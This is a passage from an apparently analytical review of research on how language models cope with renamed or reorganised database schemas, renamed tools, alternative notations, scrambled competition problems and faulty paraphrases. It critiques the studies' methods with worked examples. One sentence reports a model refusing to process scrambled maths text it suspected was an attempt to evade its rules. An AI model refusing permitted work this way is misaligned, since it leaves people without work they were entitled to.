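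To write a query, a model has to match words in the question to tables and columns, a task called *schema linking*. In the database version of the pencil problem, "Maya" is a value in the column `buyer`, and "gives" corresponds to `given_away`. The model also has to work out which tables to join and on which columns. A model that writes the whole query at once may not treat these as separate steps, but a mistake in either makes the result wrong.

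Renaming columns and reorganising tables make different parts of the task harder. Shortening `given_away` to `ga` only makes it harder to match the column to the wording of the question. Moving the gifts to a second table can leave every name clear, but the query then needs a join, and the model has to decide how to handle buyers who gave nothing away and so have no row in that table.

### Ten layouts of the same data

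*Same Data, Different Schemas* tests the effect of reorganising a database. The researchers started with an entity-relationship model, which describes the things a database covers and how they are related without specifying any tables. Their model described a social media service with accounts, channels, live streams and clips. They turned it into ten schemas and filled each one with the same data.

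The schemas differ mainly in three design decisions. A streamer is a kind of creator, and a creator is a kind of account, so a designer can keep all accounts in one table with a column for the type, or give each kind its own table. A list, such as a video's quality options, can go in a single cell or in a separate table. A link between two things can be a column in one of their tables or a table of its own.

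Four models wrote queries for 15 questions in every schema, and the researchers compared the results for each pair of schemas. They told the models to return only the columns needed to identify each answer, because the models otherwise chose such different columns that too few results matched. They then repeated the test with a retail database. The table shows the average share of schema pairs with matching results.

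| Model family | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| ChatGPT | 43.62% | 69.33% |
| DeepSeek | 33.85% | 47.4% |

Counting pairs makes the models look less consistent than counting schemas would. Ten schemas form 45 pairs, and one odd result spoils nine of them. If k schemas give the same result and each of the others gives a result of its own, the agreement is

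$$\frac{k(k-1)}{10 \times 9}$$

which is 80 percent for k = 9 and 33 percent for k = 6. Gemini's 81.6 percent is therefore about what one odd schema per question would produce, and DeepSeek's 33.85 percent is about what four would.

Some of the differences have nothing to do with the schema. One question asked which subscribers follow a creator who owns more than one channel. Two of the ten schemas stored the relevant tables in exactly the same form, yet DeepSeek wrote a correct query for one and a wrong query for the other. The wrong query also returned subscribers whose creators owned more than one channel in total, even if no single creator did.

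The researchers did not run a model twice on the same schema, so they could not measure how often results change by chance. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 to 20 percent of tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse between two identical runs of a database agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those tasks were harder and took several steps, so answers to simple questions should vary less. Still, chance could account for a good part of the 18.4 percent of social media pairs on which Gemini's results differed. It is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's 66 percent.

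The study also has no answer key, so agreement does not show that a query was right. Two queries with different meanings can return the same rows by chance, because the researchers ran them on only one dataset.

### The live streams with no clips

One social media question was "How many clips were derived from each live stream?" Suppose two clips come from stream A, one comes from stream B and none comes from stream C. One of the schemas records these sources in a separate link table with a row for each clip, and Claude's query counted the rows for each stream. With simplified names, it looks like this:

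```sql
SELECT stream, COUNT(*)
FROM clip_sources
GROUP BY stream
```

The result is 2 for A and 1 for B. Stream C has no row in the link table, so it drops out of the result without any error message. In another schema, the row for each clip names its source. There, Claude's query started from the list of streams and attached the clips to it:

```sql
SELECT s.id, COUNT(c.id)
FROM live_streams s
LEFT JOIN clips c ON c.stream = s.id
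GROUP BY s.id
```

A `LEFT JOIN` keeps every row of the first table, even those with no match in the second. The result is now 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

The words "each live stream" favour the second result, though many people would accept either. The layout apparently influenced which reading of the question Claude chose, although with one run per schema this too could be chance. Greater difficulty does not explain the difference, because Claude could have joined the list of streams to the link table in the first schema and taken the shortcut in the second by counting rows in the table of clips.

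Other queries were plainly wrong. One schema keeps live streams in the same table as other live content, with a column for the type. Claude's query left out the condition that selects live streams and counted about 2,000 extra records. Asked who had hosted the most live streams, Gemini wrote a query on the same schema that put an empty value at the top of the list, with 2,000 streams. In a schema with no separate table for creators, a query used the table of streamers instead and returned 1,480 rows rather than the correct 2,843.

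Merged tables also raise a problem for the claim that the schemas are equivalent. The models saw how each table was declared but none of its data. To select the clips from a merged table, a query has to match the stored label exactly, and some queries used "clip" where the data had "Clip". A schema with a separate table of clips doesn't need the label. The paper classes this mismatch as an error that schema differences do not cause. But unless a declaration lists the allowed labels, the ten prompts do not give the models the same information, even though the databases hold the same information.

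The paper concludes that models do best when each kind of thing has its own table, and worst with merged or mixed designs. That conclusion fits Gemini's results better than ChatGPT's. For ChatGPT, agreement was fairly high with two of the mixed schemas, and a schema with separate tables throughout was among the worst.

### Ambiguous questions and missing background

Several of the social media questions have more than one defensible answer. Seven of the 15 ask for a top 50 but give no rule for breaking ties. One of these asks for the top 50 creators with content that has at least three tags but doesn't specify how to rank them, and it was among the questions with the most disagreement. The retail questions usually specify the order and the tie-breaks, and agreement was higher for all four models. But the retail test also used newer models, so clearer questions may be only part of the reason.

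In a second retail test, the researchers added the entity-relationship model to the prompt, along with an explanation of how the schema had been built from it. Disagreement fell from an average of 28 percent across the four models to about 10 percent. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from missing information about what the tables represented. The researchers note that such a description is rarely available in practice.

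Every model still had trouble with one question, which asked for the three items of clothing that pair with the most accessories. The first item had five accessories in one schema but four in another. Since this is one of 15 questions, it could account for up to 6.7 of the remaining 10 points.

### Renaming against splitting and merging

In *EVOSCHEMA*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) made ten kinds of schema change to BIRD, a set of questions about realistic databases. They left the questions alone and rewrote the reference queries where a change required it, so they could measure lost accuracy against a correct answer. Language models produced the split and merged tables. About 30 percent of those were of low quality, so people checked and corrected the ones used for testing.

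The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right result. The GPT models are from 2023. Code Llama has seven billion parameters, and the researchers had trained it on BIRD with its original schemas.

| Change | Questions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,068 | 47 | 44 | 58 |
| Columns renamed | 947 | 45 | 43 | 54 |
| Tables renamed | 1,063 | 47 | 43 | 56 |
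| Tables split | 824 | 47 | 40 | 38 |
| Tables merged | 569 | 45 | 37 | 43 |
| Unneeded tables added | 1,014 | 48 | 44 | 40 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that changes to tables do much more damage than changes to columns. This held for Code Llama and the three other small models they trained on the original schemas, but not for GPT-4, which stayed within two points of its original score in every row of their results.

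The rows are not strictly comparable, because each covers a different set of questions. For example, tables can be merged only for questions that involve at least two of them, and those questions are probably harder even before the merge. People also graded samples of 200 questions for each change. GPT-4 scored 62 on the original schemas, 57 after columns were renamed, 57 after tables were split and 55 after tables were merged. With samples of that size, chance could produce gaps of up to about nine points.

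Code Llama's loss from unneeded tables was large because in training it had only seen the tables that each question required, so it learned to join every table in the prompt. Retraining it with some unneeded tables included raised its score for choosing the right tables from 57.88 to 88.01, close to the 89.77 it had achieved on the original schemas. Adding an unneeded table is closer to adding irrelevant text than to changing the schema, though, since the original tables keep their names and structure.

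The extra training did not help with split tables, where the score for choosing the right tables fell from 71.99 to 67.27. Splitting a table evidently causes a different problem: the model has to find information in more places and connect it, which would be harder for a person too.

### From abbreviations to meaningless codes

Names can also change while the structure stays fixed. *EGREFINE* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which 691 column names are abbreviations, such as `cntry` for `country`. The abbreviations lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 1.9, 3.7 and 4.2 points with three different prompting methods.

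The researchers then had a model propose clearer names and kept only those that improved results on the benchmark. These names recovered the whole loss with the first method, about two-thirds of it with the second and 15 percent with the third. Names that the model ranked as best, but that were not tested this way, made two of the three methods perform worse than they had with the abbreviations. The recoveries are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the names by their effect on the benchmark's own questions.

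An abbreviation like `cntry` preserves most of the original name. Khoeurn and colleagues instead replaced every table and column name in 30 databases with a code such as `t_8e107`, leaving the data unchanged. Their agent works from a business vocabulary, which describes the data in everyday terms, but its final query has to use the actual table and column names. They tested two versions of the agent on both the original and the renamed databases. One version had a lookup tool that returned the table and column behind each term, while the other had to guess the names from the vocabulary. The table gives success rates on 135 tasks, averaged over three runs.

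| Model | Lookup, original names | Lookup, codes | Guessing, original names | Guessing, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.4% | 87.4% | 76.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64.2% | 60.7% | 51.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.7% | 17.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

The codes lowered Gemini's score by 54.6 points when it had to guess their meanings. With the lookup, the score fell by one point, which is well within the variation between runs. So Gemini could write queries with meaningless names almost as well as with ordinary ones, provided it could look up what each name stood for.

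The guessing agent could not look up the codes, because most of the databases' documentation described the data without giving them. Its remaining successes came from sample queries that happened to contain the codes. On 24 tasks, the descriptions it saw contained no codes, and none of the three models succeeded in any run of those tasks. A careful person would have failed too. The 54.6 points therefore measure how much information the original names carried and are not evidence that the model reasons badly when names change.

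The results with wrong names were more informative than those with meaningless ones. In an earlier version of the experiment, 213 of the 2,312 descriptions in the vocabulary still mentioned the old names. Although the lookup returned the correct codes, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate was only 37.5 percent, compared with 60.7 percent when the descriptions were up to date. The difference was smaller for Gemini, which scored 84.4 percent with the outdated descriptions and 87.4 percent with the updated ones. With another tool in place of the lookup, Gemini scored 10.9 points lower than on the original databases, and the researchers traced about half of that drop to queries that used the outdated names.

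These failures come closer to reliance on a surface cue, because the agent could obtain the correct name and sometimes used a familiar one instead. But the documentation also contained false statements, which can mislead people too, so the test shows difficulty with resolving contradictions as much as with renaming.

### Synonyms in spreadsheet headers

A third kind of renaming replaces one clear column name with another. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight models analyse spreadsheets and other data files by writing and running code. They made 12 kinds of change that left the correct answer the same and counted how often a model failed a task it had solved before the change. The average failure rate ranged from 9.10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 36.99 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

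Replacing column headers with synonyms, reordering rows and reordering columns were among the least harmful changes. The models could also look at the cells under a header, which often show what the column holds. The most harmful change for every model was adding rows that did not record real observations, such as totals or test entries, even though each of these rows had a label identifying it as such. For seven of the eight models, the second most harmful change was splitting a spreadsheet's contents across several sheets or merging them into fewer.

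The published procedure has no step for keeping only the edits that caused failures, which would inflate the benchmark's failure rates. An edit passed if automatic checks, a model that had not seen the notes on how the edit was made, and at least 90 percent of the expert votes all supported it as valid and preserving the answer. Whether the edit would make the tested models fail was not a criterion.

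However, the instructions favoured edits that could cause errors. A header synonym qualified only if someone could plausibly misread it and get a different result or none. Similar conditions applied to converted units and misleading extra columns, but not to reordered rows or columns. The reported rate for synonyms therefore probably overstates the harm of an ordinary renaming, yet synonyms still ranked among the mildest changes.

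The synonyms also had to be exact. The instructions ruled out pairs such as "supplier" and "service provider", because one table could have separate columns for the two. This rule would probably have excluded replacements like "ladder of necessities" for "hierarchy of needs". It may be one reason synonyms did so much less harm here than in the multiple-choice experiments.

All 12 failure rates share another upward bias because they cover only tasks that the model solved the first time. They include chance failures on the second attempt as if the change had caused them, but leave out chance successes on tasks the model had first failed.

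### Renamed tools and false descriptions

A tool definition does a similar job to a database schema, and it usually describes the tool in words as well as listing its name and fields. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models on 16 simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. They edited the definitions, the user's requests, the tools' results and the reports of whether a call had worked.

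| What changed | Average success | What the model still had |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% | Everything |
| Tool names | 93.0% | The description and the fields |
| Tool descriptions, made more abstract | 92.7% | The name, the fields and a vaguer description |
| The user's request | 77.3% | In some cases, an incomplete or contradictory request |
| Reports of whether the call worked | 68.8% | In some cases, a situation with a different right answer |
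| Returned results with evidence missing | 14.2% | Often too little to recover the answer |

Changes to names and changes to descriptions each lowered scores by about five points. Most failures after changes to the definitions came from choosing the wrong tool. In a follow-up on 30 such tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 21. When the researchers printed an alias beside each altered name, it succeeded on all 30. Restoring the meaning of the names removed the damage, as it did with the lookup for coded column names.

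The worst result, for missing evidence, mostly reflects lost information rather than wrong reasoning. An annotator judged whether the answer was still at least partly recoverable from 60 of the damaged results. It was in all 20 with light edits, 14 of the 20 with medium edits and 7 of the 20 with heavy edits. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks were not systematically unsolvable. That is fair for the lightly edited results, where the models missed answers that a person could at least partly recover. But the heavy edits usually destroyed the answer, so the models could not have recovered it by reasoning.

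*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks of long, realistic work. Its edits removed information, added irrelevant information or made information false. Among the edits to tool definitions, rewriting a description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool.

The new descriptions in that comparison were false, so it does not show that models are unusually sensitive to how a description is worded. The tool still worked as before, so a call based on the false description produced no error message to warn the agent. Xu and colleagues also inspected 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, covering all their kinds of edit, and found that the agent rarely questioned the altered material. This is a serious weakness in an agent that has to work with outdated documentation, but it is not a failure of invariance, because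 a false description and a true one do not mean the same thing. A suitable test would reword the description accurately. The closest example here is the abstract descriptions in ToolRobustBench, which lowered scores by five points.

The small effect of renaming tools matches the result from the insider-trading scenario, where tool names affected the agents' decisions much less than wording did on average. Neither study shows the effect of splitting, merging or nesting a tool's fields, which would be the equivalent of reorganising a database.

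### Lost names, missing information and harder queries

Some of the most dramatic figures in this research come from edits that removed or spoiled necessary information. These edits did not test invariance, because they left no correct answer to preserve. When Shi and colleagues deleted necessary data or made it contradictory, the models should have declined to answer or asked for clarification, but they were too ready to answer. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged only 24.21 out of 100 on a score for declining or asking. When the researchers gave two different columns the same header, the models almost never detected the conflict.

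New names do little damage when the information remains available. Abbreviating column names lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by two to four points, renaming columns lowered GPT-4's by about two, and using meaningless codes lowered Gemini's by about one when it could look them up. Unexplained codes caused a 54.6-point loss, but nearly all of it disappeared when the lookup supplied their meanings, so it came from missing information. A loss of accuracy after an informative name is removed is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on surface cues, as with technical terms such as "hierarchy of needs".

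Reorganising the tables causes more varied damage. In the retail test, disagreement fell from 28 to about 10 percent once the models knew what the tables represented, so roughly two-thirds of it came from missing background. The rest came from harder queries, loosely worded questions and chance, which the study could not separate because it did not repeat its runs. Small trained models did much worse when tables were split, most likely because the queries became harder. Learning to ignore unneeded tables did not help them. But query difficulty cannot explain why live streams were missing from one result, because the correct query was equally simple in both schemas.

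None of these studies tested renaming and reorganising separately and together on the same databases, with an answer key and repeated runs. In the closest comparison, on BIRD, Code Llama lost 20 points when tables were split and four when columns were renamed, while GPT-4 lost two points or less from either change.

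## Experiments that put the same problem in another notation or format

Experiments that change the notation can avoid the faulty rewrites that complicate paraphrase experiments. The experimenter starts with one exact object, such as an electronic circuit or a network of points, and a program prints it in several notations and computes the correct answer. However, the versions are certain to be equivalent only if the program prints everything a solver needs in each notation.

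### One circuit in fifteen notations

*Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* reports an experiment with logic circuits. A logic gate turns inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. For example, a NOR gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 0, and a NAND gate outputs 0 only if all its inputs are 1. The researchers' program generated 100 random circuits with five or six inputs and 12 to 16 gates, and printed each one in 15 formats. The models had to work out how many of a circuit's outputs would change if one input flipped.

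In the published example, input `IN_3` flips from 0 to 1, and the answer is that no outputs change. One output comes from a NOR gate that also receives a fixed 1, so it stays at 0. The other comes from a NAND gate that also receives a fixed 0, so it stays at 1.

| Format | How it states the circuit | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expression | One formula for each output | 100.00% | 100.00% |
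| Layered plan | Gates grouped by stage | 95.00% | 99.17% |
| Lisp tree | Nested brackets | 93.75% | 92.50% |
| Netlist | A hardware-style list of gates | 92.50% | 100.00% |
| Graph list | Gates first, then connections | 90.00% | 100.00% |
| Natural language | Prose | 88.75% | 100.00% |
| Compact notation | One-letter codes for gates | 83.75% | 85.42% |
| Dependency chain | Arrows and logical symbols | 73.75% | 79.17% |
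| Reverse Polish | Operators after their inputs, no brackets | 71.25% | 72.08% |
| Dataflow | Streams passing through a pipeline | 45.00% | 85.42% |
| Matrix | A grid of connections | 27.50% | 32.50% |
| Constraints | Variables and the rules they obey | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Partial truth table | Gate values in order of calculation | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Petri net | Tokens moving between places | 13.75% | 20.83% |
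| Signal trace | Gate values at each time step | 12.50% | 20.42% |

These are the largest differences between supposedly equivalent versions in any of the experiments so far. The paper describes the formats as strictly equivalent, but its printed examples show that at least four of them leave out or distort part of the circuit:

- Compact notation writes NOT, NAND and NOR all as "N". A gate with one input must be NOT, but a gate with two could be either of the others.
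- Reverse Polish notation can do without brackets only if each operator takes a fixed number of inputs. Here many gates can take two or three, so the same text can describe two different circuits.
- The signal trace has entries such as `G0 ← OR(101) → 1`, which give the values entering a gate but not where they come from. Nobody could tell from this which gates depend on `IN_3`.
- The dependency chain writes a NOT gate as `NOT(¬IN_5)`. Read literally, the two negations cancel out.

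The lowest scores may not measure reasoning at all. GPT-5-chat scored between 20.4 and 21.3 percent in four very different formats. A model that could not trace the connections, and so answered "0" every time, would get the same score in every format. (A score of exactly 21.25 percent with no variation between runs also suggests that the models answered 80 questions, not 100, since 17 out of 80 is 21.25 percent.)

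Five of the printed examples clearly contain the whole problem: the prose, the netlist, the graph list, the Lisp tree and the Boolean expression. On these, Qwen3-32B scored between 88.75 and 100 percent, and GPT-5-chat between 92.5 and 100 percent. Even here, the Boolean expression makes the task easier. In the example it leaves out four of the 16 gates, which cannot affect the outputs, and it reduces the first output to a single formula:

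$$\neg\big((\text{IN}_3 \vee \neg \text{IN}_3) \vee (\text{IN}_5 \oplus \text{IN}_2) \vee \text{IN}_4\big)$$

Here ∨ means "or" and ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". Since `IN_4` is 1, the part inside the outer brackets is true whatever `IN_3` is. A solver who starts from the netlist has to trace several gates to find this out.

The comparison between the dataflow and netlist formats is the best evidence of sensitivity to notation. The dataflow example names each gate, its type and its inputs, much as the netlist does, yet Qwen3-32B scored 45 percent with dataflow and 92.5 percent with the netlist. GPT-5-chat scored 15 points lower with dataflow than with the netlist, so the size of the drop depended heavily on the model.

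### What the 96.8 percent figure measures

The same paper also examined Qwen3-32B's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. The researchers averaged the final layer's hidden states over all the tokens of a problem, which gave one point for each circuit in each format. The points formed 15 tight clusters, one for each format. Differences between formats accounted for 96.8 percent of the variance, and the paper attributes the other 3.2 percent to logical content. It concludes that the model never merges its internal versions of the same problem.

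The data do not support that conclusion, because a small share of the variance can hold the whole answer. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers. The first is 5.5 for problems in prose and −5.5 for problems in code. The second is 1 if the answer is yes and −1 if it is no, in either format. If formats and answers are evenly mixed, the variances are 5.5² = 30.25 and 1² = 1, so the share due to format is

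$$\frac{30.25}{30.25 + 1} = 96.8\%$$

Yet the second number gives the right answer every time and takes no account of format.

The averaging also biases the result towards format. Format already explained 97.8 percent of the variance at layer 0, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined any of them, so the figure can only reflect which tokens each text contains and how often. A Petri net and a paragraph of prose use very different tokens. Two circuits in the same format differ mainly in how nearly the same tokens are arranged, and averaging at layer 0 discards that arrangement. A final layer that prepares the next token can also be expected to encode the format, even if other layers have already computed the answer.

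Boolean expressions and layered plans fell into separate clusters, but the model scored 95 percent or more on both, so separate clusters do not prevent correct answers. A more informative test would be to train a simple program to read a gate's value from hidden states in one format, then try it on another. Success would show that the model represents the circuit's logic the same way in both formats.

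The researchers also measured how narrowly the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, focused on logically important tokens. The score was very low for the Petri net and highest for Reverse Polish notation, at 0.423. Yet accuracy was 71 percent for Reverse Polish notation and 89 percent for natural language, which had an attention score of 0.348. The researchers describe the measure as exploratory, and it does not explain the accuracy ranking.

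### Networks as prose, lists and grids

Graph problems are a cleaner test because each standard format is simple and describes the whole graph. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are joined by links. If A is linked to B and B to C, a program can write this as a sentence, as a list of each node's neighbours, or as a grid with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair.

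In *GTA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 24 kinds of graph problem in four formats: prose, a structured template, a list of neighbours and a grid. The table shows the gap between the best and worst formats for six of the models.

| Model | Worst format | Best format | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.4% | 29.4% | 2.0 |
| Phi-4 | 38.8% | 44.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.4% | 40.7% | 7.3 |
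| QwQ-32B | 62.1% | 71.3% | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 1.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.4% | 90.2% | 2.8 |

The gaps between formats were larger on single tasks than in the averages. When the question was whether two nodes in a sparse graph were connected, accuracy ranged from 60.5 to 89.1 percent across the formats. No format was best everywhere. Grids tended to suit graphs with many links, and the structured template suited trees, which are graphs without loops. Putting all four formats in one prompt lowered GPT-4o's score to 40.3 percent, from 47.6 percent with its best format.

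Other studies found even less sensitivity in strong models. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) reports similar performance across four formats, including lists and tables. According to *Lost in Serialization* (2025), gpt-oss-120b scored about 88 percent on all but one of the formats tested.

Length did far more damage than format. In another experiment, *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* kept the graphs the same, with 80 nodes and 200 links, but gave the nodes longer and longer names, which left the answers and the required calculations unchanged. As the text grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one task fell from 100 to 22 percent, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 68 to 10 percent. The result shows a weakness with long texts rather than a dependence on particular names.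 A person would also struggle to keep track of 200 links spread through 64,000 tokens, which is roughly the length of a short novel.

### Geometry in words, coordinates and vectors

In geometry, changing the notation often changes the solution method too. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) states each of 158 textbook problems in three ways. The Euclidean version describes the figure in words, the coordinate version gives the positions of its points, and the vector version uses arrows with a length and direction. Gemini Pro wrote the versions and mathematical experts checked them, so their equivalence depends on review, as it does for paraphrases.

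Averaged over 11 models, accuracy was about 45 percent on the Euclidean versions of the geometry problems, 41 percent on the coordinate versions and 38 percent on the vector versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, scoring 60 percent on the Euclidean versions and 46 percent on the vector versions. There were 11 problems where it failed only the vector version and two where it failed only the Euclidean version.

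The researchers say that the versions preserve the solution path, but their own example shows otherwise. A right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 has an area of ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. To find the same area from the corners A, B and C in vector form, a solver computes

$$\text{area} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\overrightarrow{AB} \times \overrightarrow{AC}\big|$$

By their count, this takes six subtractions to find the two vectors, then six multiplications and three subtractions to combine them, then three squares and a square root, and a model can make a mistake at any step. After the researchers controlled for text length and symbol density, the effect of the notation remained significant for eight of the 11 models. They did not control for the number of steps, and they acknowledge that this could explain the effect.

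They also asked six of the models to convert each problem to Euclidean form before solving it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the vector versions rose from 45 to 97 percent, which the researchers see as proof that the model could already solve the problems and was only sensitive to notation. But its score on the Euclidean versions, which needed no conversion, also rose from 58 to 95 percent, and Claude Haiku's rose from 60 to 94 percent. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than conversion, such as the extra round of work or differences in how the models gave their answers. Conversion itself can explain only the closing of the gap between versions, about 15 points for each of these models.

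There is also reason to doubt the scoring. The paper proves that a model must give matching answers at least as often as it gets all three versions right, since three right answers always match. In the conversion test, the published figures violate this rule for five of the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash reportedly got all three versions right on 94.8 percent of problems but gave matching answers on only 81.2 percent. Perhaps the scoring accepted both "1/2" and "0.5" as correct but did not count them as matching.

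### Stories, equations and programs

If the extra arithmetic causes the failures, letting a computer do it should remove them. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, tested this with algebra problems based on a set of 85 that psychologists had used to study people. Each problem had three main forms:

- **Story:** George rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3 miles per hour. How far did he go if the trip took six hours?
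- **Equation:** Solve x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6.
- **Equation in words:** Some number, multiplied by the sum of 1/20 and 1/3, gives 6. What is the number?

Five models first had to give the answer without writing out any working. They then had to write a Python program that computed it, and the researchers ran the program.

Accuracy varied with the form in both conditions. Having the models write programs did not consistently narrow the gap between a model's best and worst form, and for Llama 3.3 70B the gap grew. So arithmetic mistakes cannot be the only cause of the variation. Some programs also failed in new ways, by crashing or by breaking the strict output rules. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures were violations of the output rules, which are not mathematical errors.

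The size of the effect is uncertain. Nath and colleagues call the sensitivity to form substantial in one place and the gaps modest in another. Their significance tests compare the two ways of answering, not the three forms, so they do not show whether the differences between forms could be due to chance.

The three forms also require different work. To solve the story, the solver has to realise that the distance is the same in both directions and that time is distance divided by speed. Both facts are already built into the equation. A model that solves the equation but not the story may be good at algebra and poor at setting up problems. That would be a limit on its reasoning, not a reaction to surface cues.

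### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) adds work almost entirely by making problems harder to read. It applies 13 distortions to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Some distortions reverse the order of words or the letters within them, some weave two problems together, and others write the text into a grid along a winding path. The researchers confirmed that a program could recover every original problem, and for all but the simplest distortion they told the models how to decode the text before solving it.

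The grids below show two of the distortions applied to "BUYS 3 BOXES", with underscores for spaces. In the first grid, the text runs right along the top row, left along the second and right along the third. In the second, it runs down the first column and up the next, continuing to alternate.

```text
Horizontal    Vertical
BUYS          B3_S
B_3_          U_BE
OXES          YSOX
```

Horizontal grids keep many words or parts of words together, while vertical grids separate every letter from its neighbours. A token usually covers several letters, so separated letters give the models unfamiliar input. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 percent with horizontal grids and 65 percent with vertical ones, and Qwen3-30B scored 16 percent and about 1 percent respectively.

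On average across all the distortions, GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. The open models did much worse. Qwen3-30B lost 47 percent and Nemotron-7B lost 53 percent, and some open models scored zero when the letters of two problems alternated. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, but mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text, which doesn't show whether it could have solved the problems. The researchers suspect that the text triggered its safety filters because it looked like an attempt to get around its rules.

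The benchmark does not score decoding separately, so a low score can come from failing to decode the text or failing to solve the problem. If a model decodes a share d of the texts and solves a share s of the problems it has decoded, its accuracy will be about d × s. A model that can solve 80 percent of the original problems but decode only 20 percent of the texts would score about 16 percent, even if its mathematical ability were unaffected. Asking the models only to recover the text would have shown how much of the loss came from each step.

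Decoding the scrambled text could also interfere with solving the problem. Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on it than on the same kind of problem alone, so a long stretch of earlier work can lower accuracy even without scrambled text. Some failures on scrambled problems were unfinished attempts, because any response that reached 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per problem when the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, and solved none.

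Whether failing to decode a text counts as a reasoning failure depends on what the test is meant to measure. Following an explicit rule through many small steps is a kind of reasoning, so a model that can't do it has a limitation. But this failure doesn't show that the model can't do the mathematics, because it never had the problem in readable form. It also isn't evidence that the model relies on surface cues, since those should lead it towards a particular wrong answer.

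*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that solved graph problems by writing code. Accuracy rose by an average of 24.0 points when their programs could load the graph from a file instead of including it inline. The graph and the question were the same, so many of the original errors probably came from copying the data into the code.

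### When one form needs more steps

People are sensitive to notation too. Few people who understand multiplication could multiply XLVII by XIX without first converting the numerals to 47 and 19. Nath and colleagues cite classroom research by Koedinger and Nathan, which showed that students often succeed or fail because of a problem's form rather than its underlying mathematics. Mayer's research on algebra stories, the source of the 85 problems, also found that a problem's form strongly influenced how people tried to solve it.

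A drop in accuracy after a change of notation can't show that models reason differently from people unless people have attempted the same versions. Golikov and colleagues describe their distortions as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but report no test of this. *InvariantBench* did test people, who were almost perfectly consistent, so the models' failures there are harder to attribute to difficulties that people share.

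Two versions of a problem should count as equivalent only if each contains enough information to recover the other. The scrambled AIME problems meet this standard, but the signal traces do not. Versions that meet it can still require different amounts of work, as the vector problems do. To attribute errors to the notation itself, an experiment needs versions that take about the same number of steps, or a separate measurement of the extra work. The same difficulty arises when reorganised database tables require a longer query.

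The prose, netlist and graph-list versions of the circuits come close to meeting both conditions. GPT-5-chat solved every problem in all three versions, and Qwen3-32B's scores differed by less than four points across them. The average gaps between graph formats were also below ten points for every model. The dataflow circuits are still an exception, and neither missing information nor extra steps obviously explains it, at least for Qwen3-32B.

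## Checks on whether the measured failures are real

Several of the largest losses in these experiments shrank once someone looked closely at the changed questions. A study can report brittleness that isn't there because the changed question has a different answer, because a strict score magnifies ordinary mistakes, or because the model's answers vary even when the question stays the same. There is a test for each problem, but few studies have run all three.

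### Rewrites that change the meaning

*FormInv* tests whether models judge a mathematical theorem the same way when its wording changes. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which fall into eight families, such as replacing a term with its definition or swapping the sides of a comparison. The first version has 50 true theorems and 366 statements in total. Nine models judged each statement true or false.

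One theorem states that a number that divides both m and n also divides their sum. GPT-4o had instructions to vary the connecting words and preserve the exact logical content. It wrote that a number divides the sum of two numbers "exactly when it divides each." In symbols, where a | m means "a divides m", the one-way arrow became a two-way arrow:

$$\text{Original: } (a \mid m \text{ and } a \mid n) \rightarrow a \mid (m+n)$$

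$$\text{Paraphrase: } (a \mid m \text{ and } a \mid n) \leftrightarrow a \mid (m+n)$$

"Exactly when" means "if and only if", so the paraphrase also implies that any number that divides the sum must divide each term. That is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. The scoring therefore counted the correct answer, "false", as an error.

Seven of the 15 audited paraphrases with new connecting words, or 47 percent, contained the same error. The other families of paraphrases had far fewer errors, and the researchers flagged only 11 statements in the whole set. The errors still distorted the comparison between families. Four models failed an average of 22.2 percent of the statements with new connecting words, compared with 8.7 percent for the next worst family. Without the seven faulty paraphrases, the first figure fell to about 11 percent, and most of the gap disappeared.

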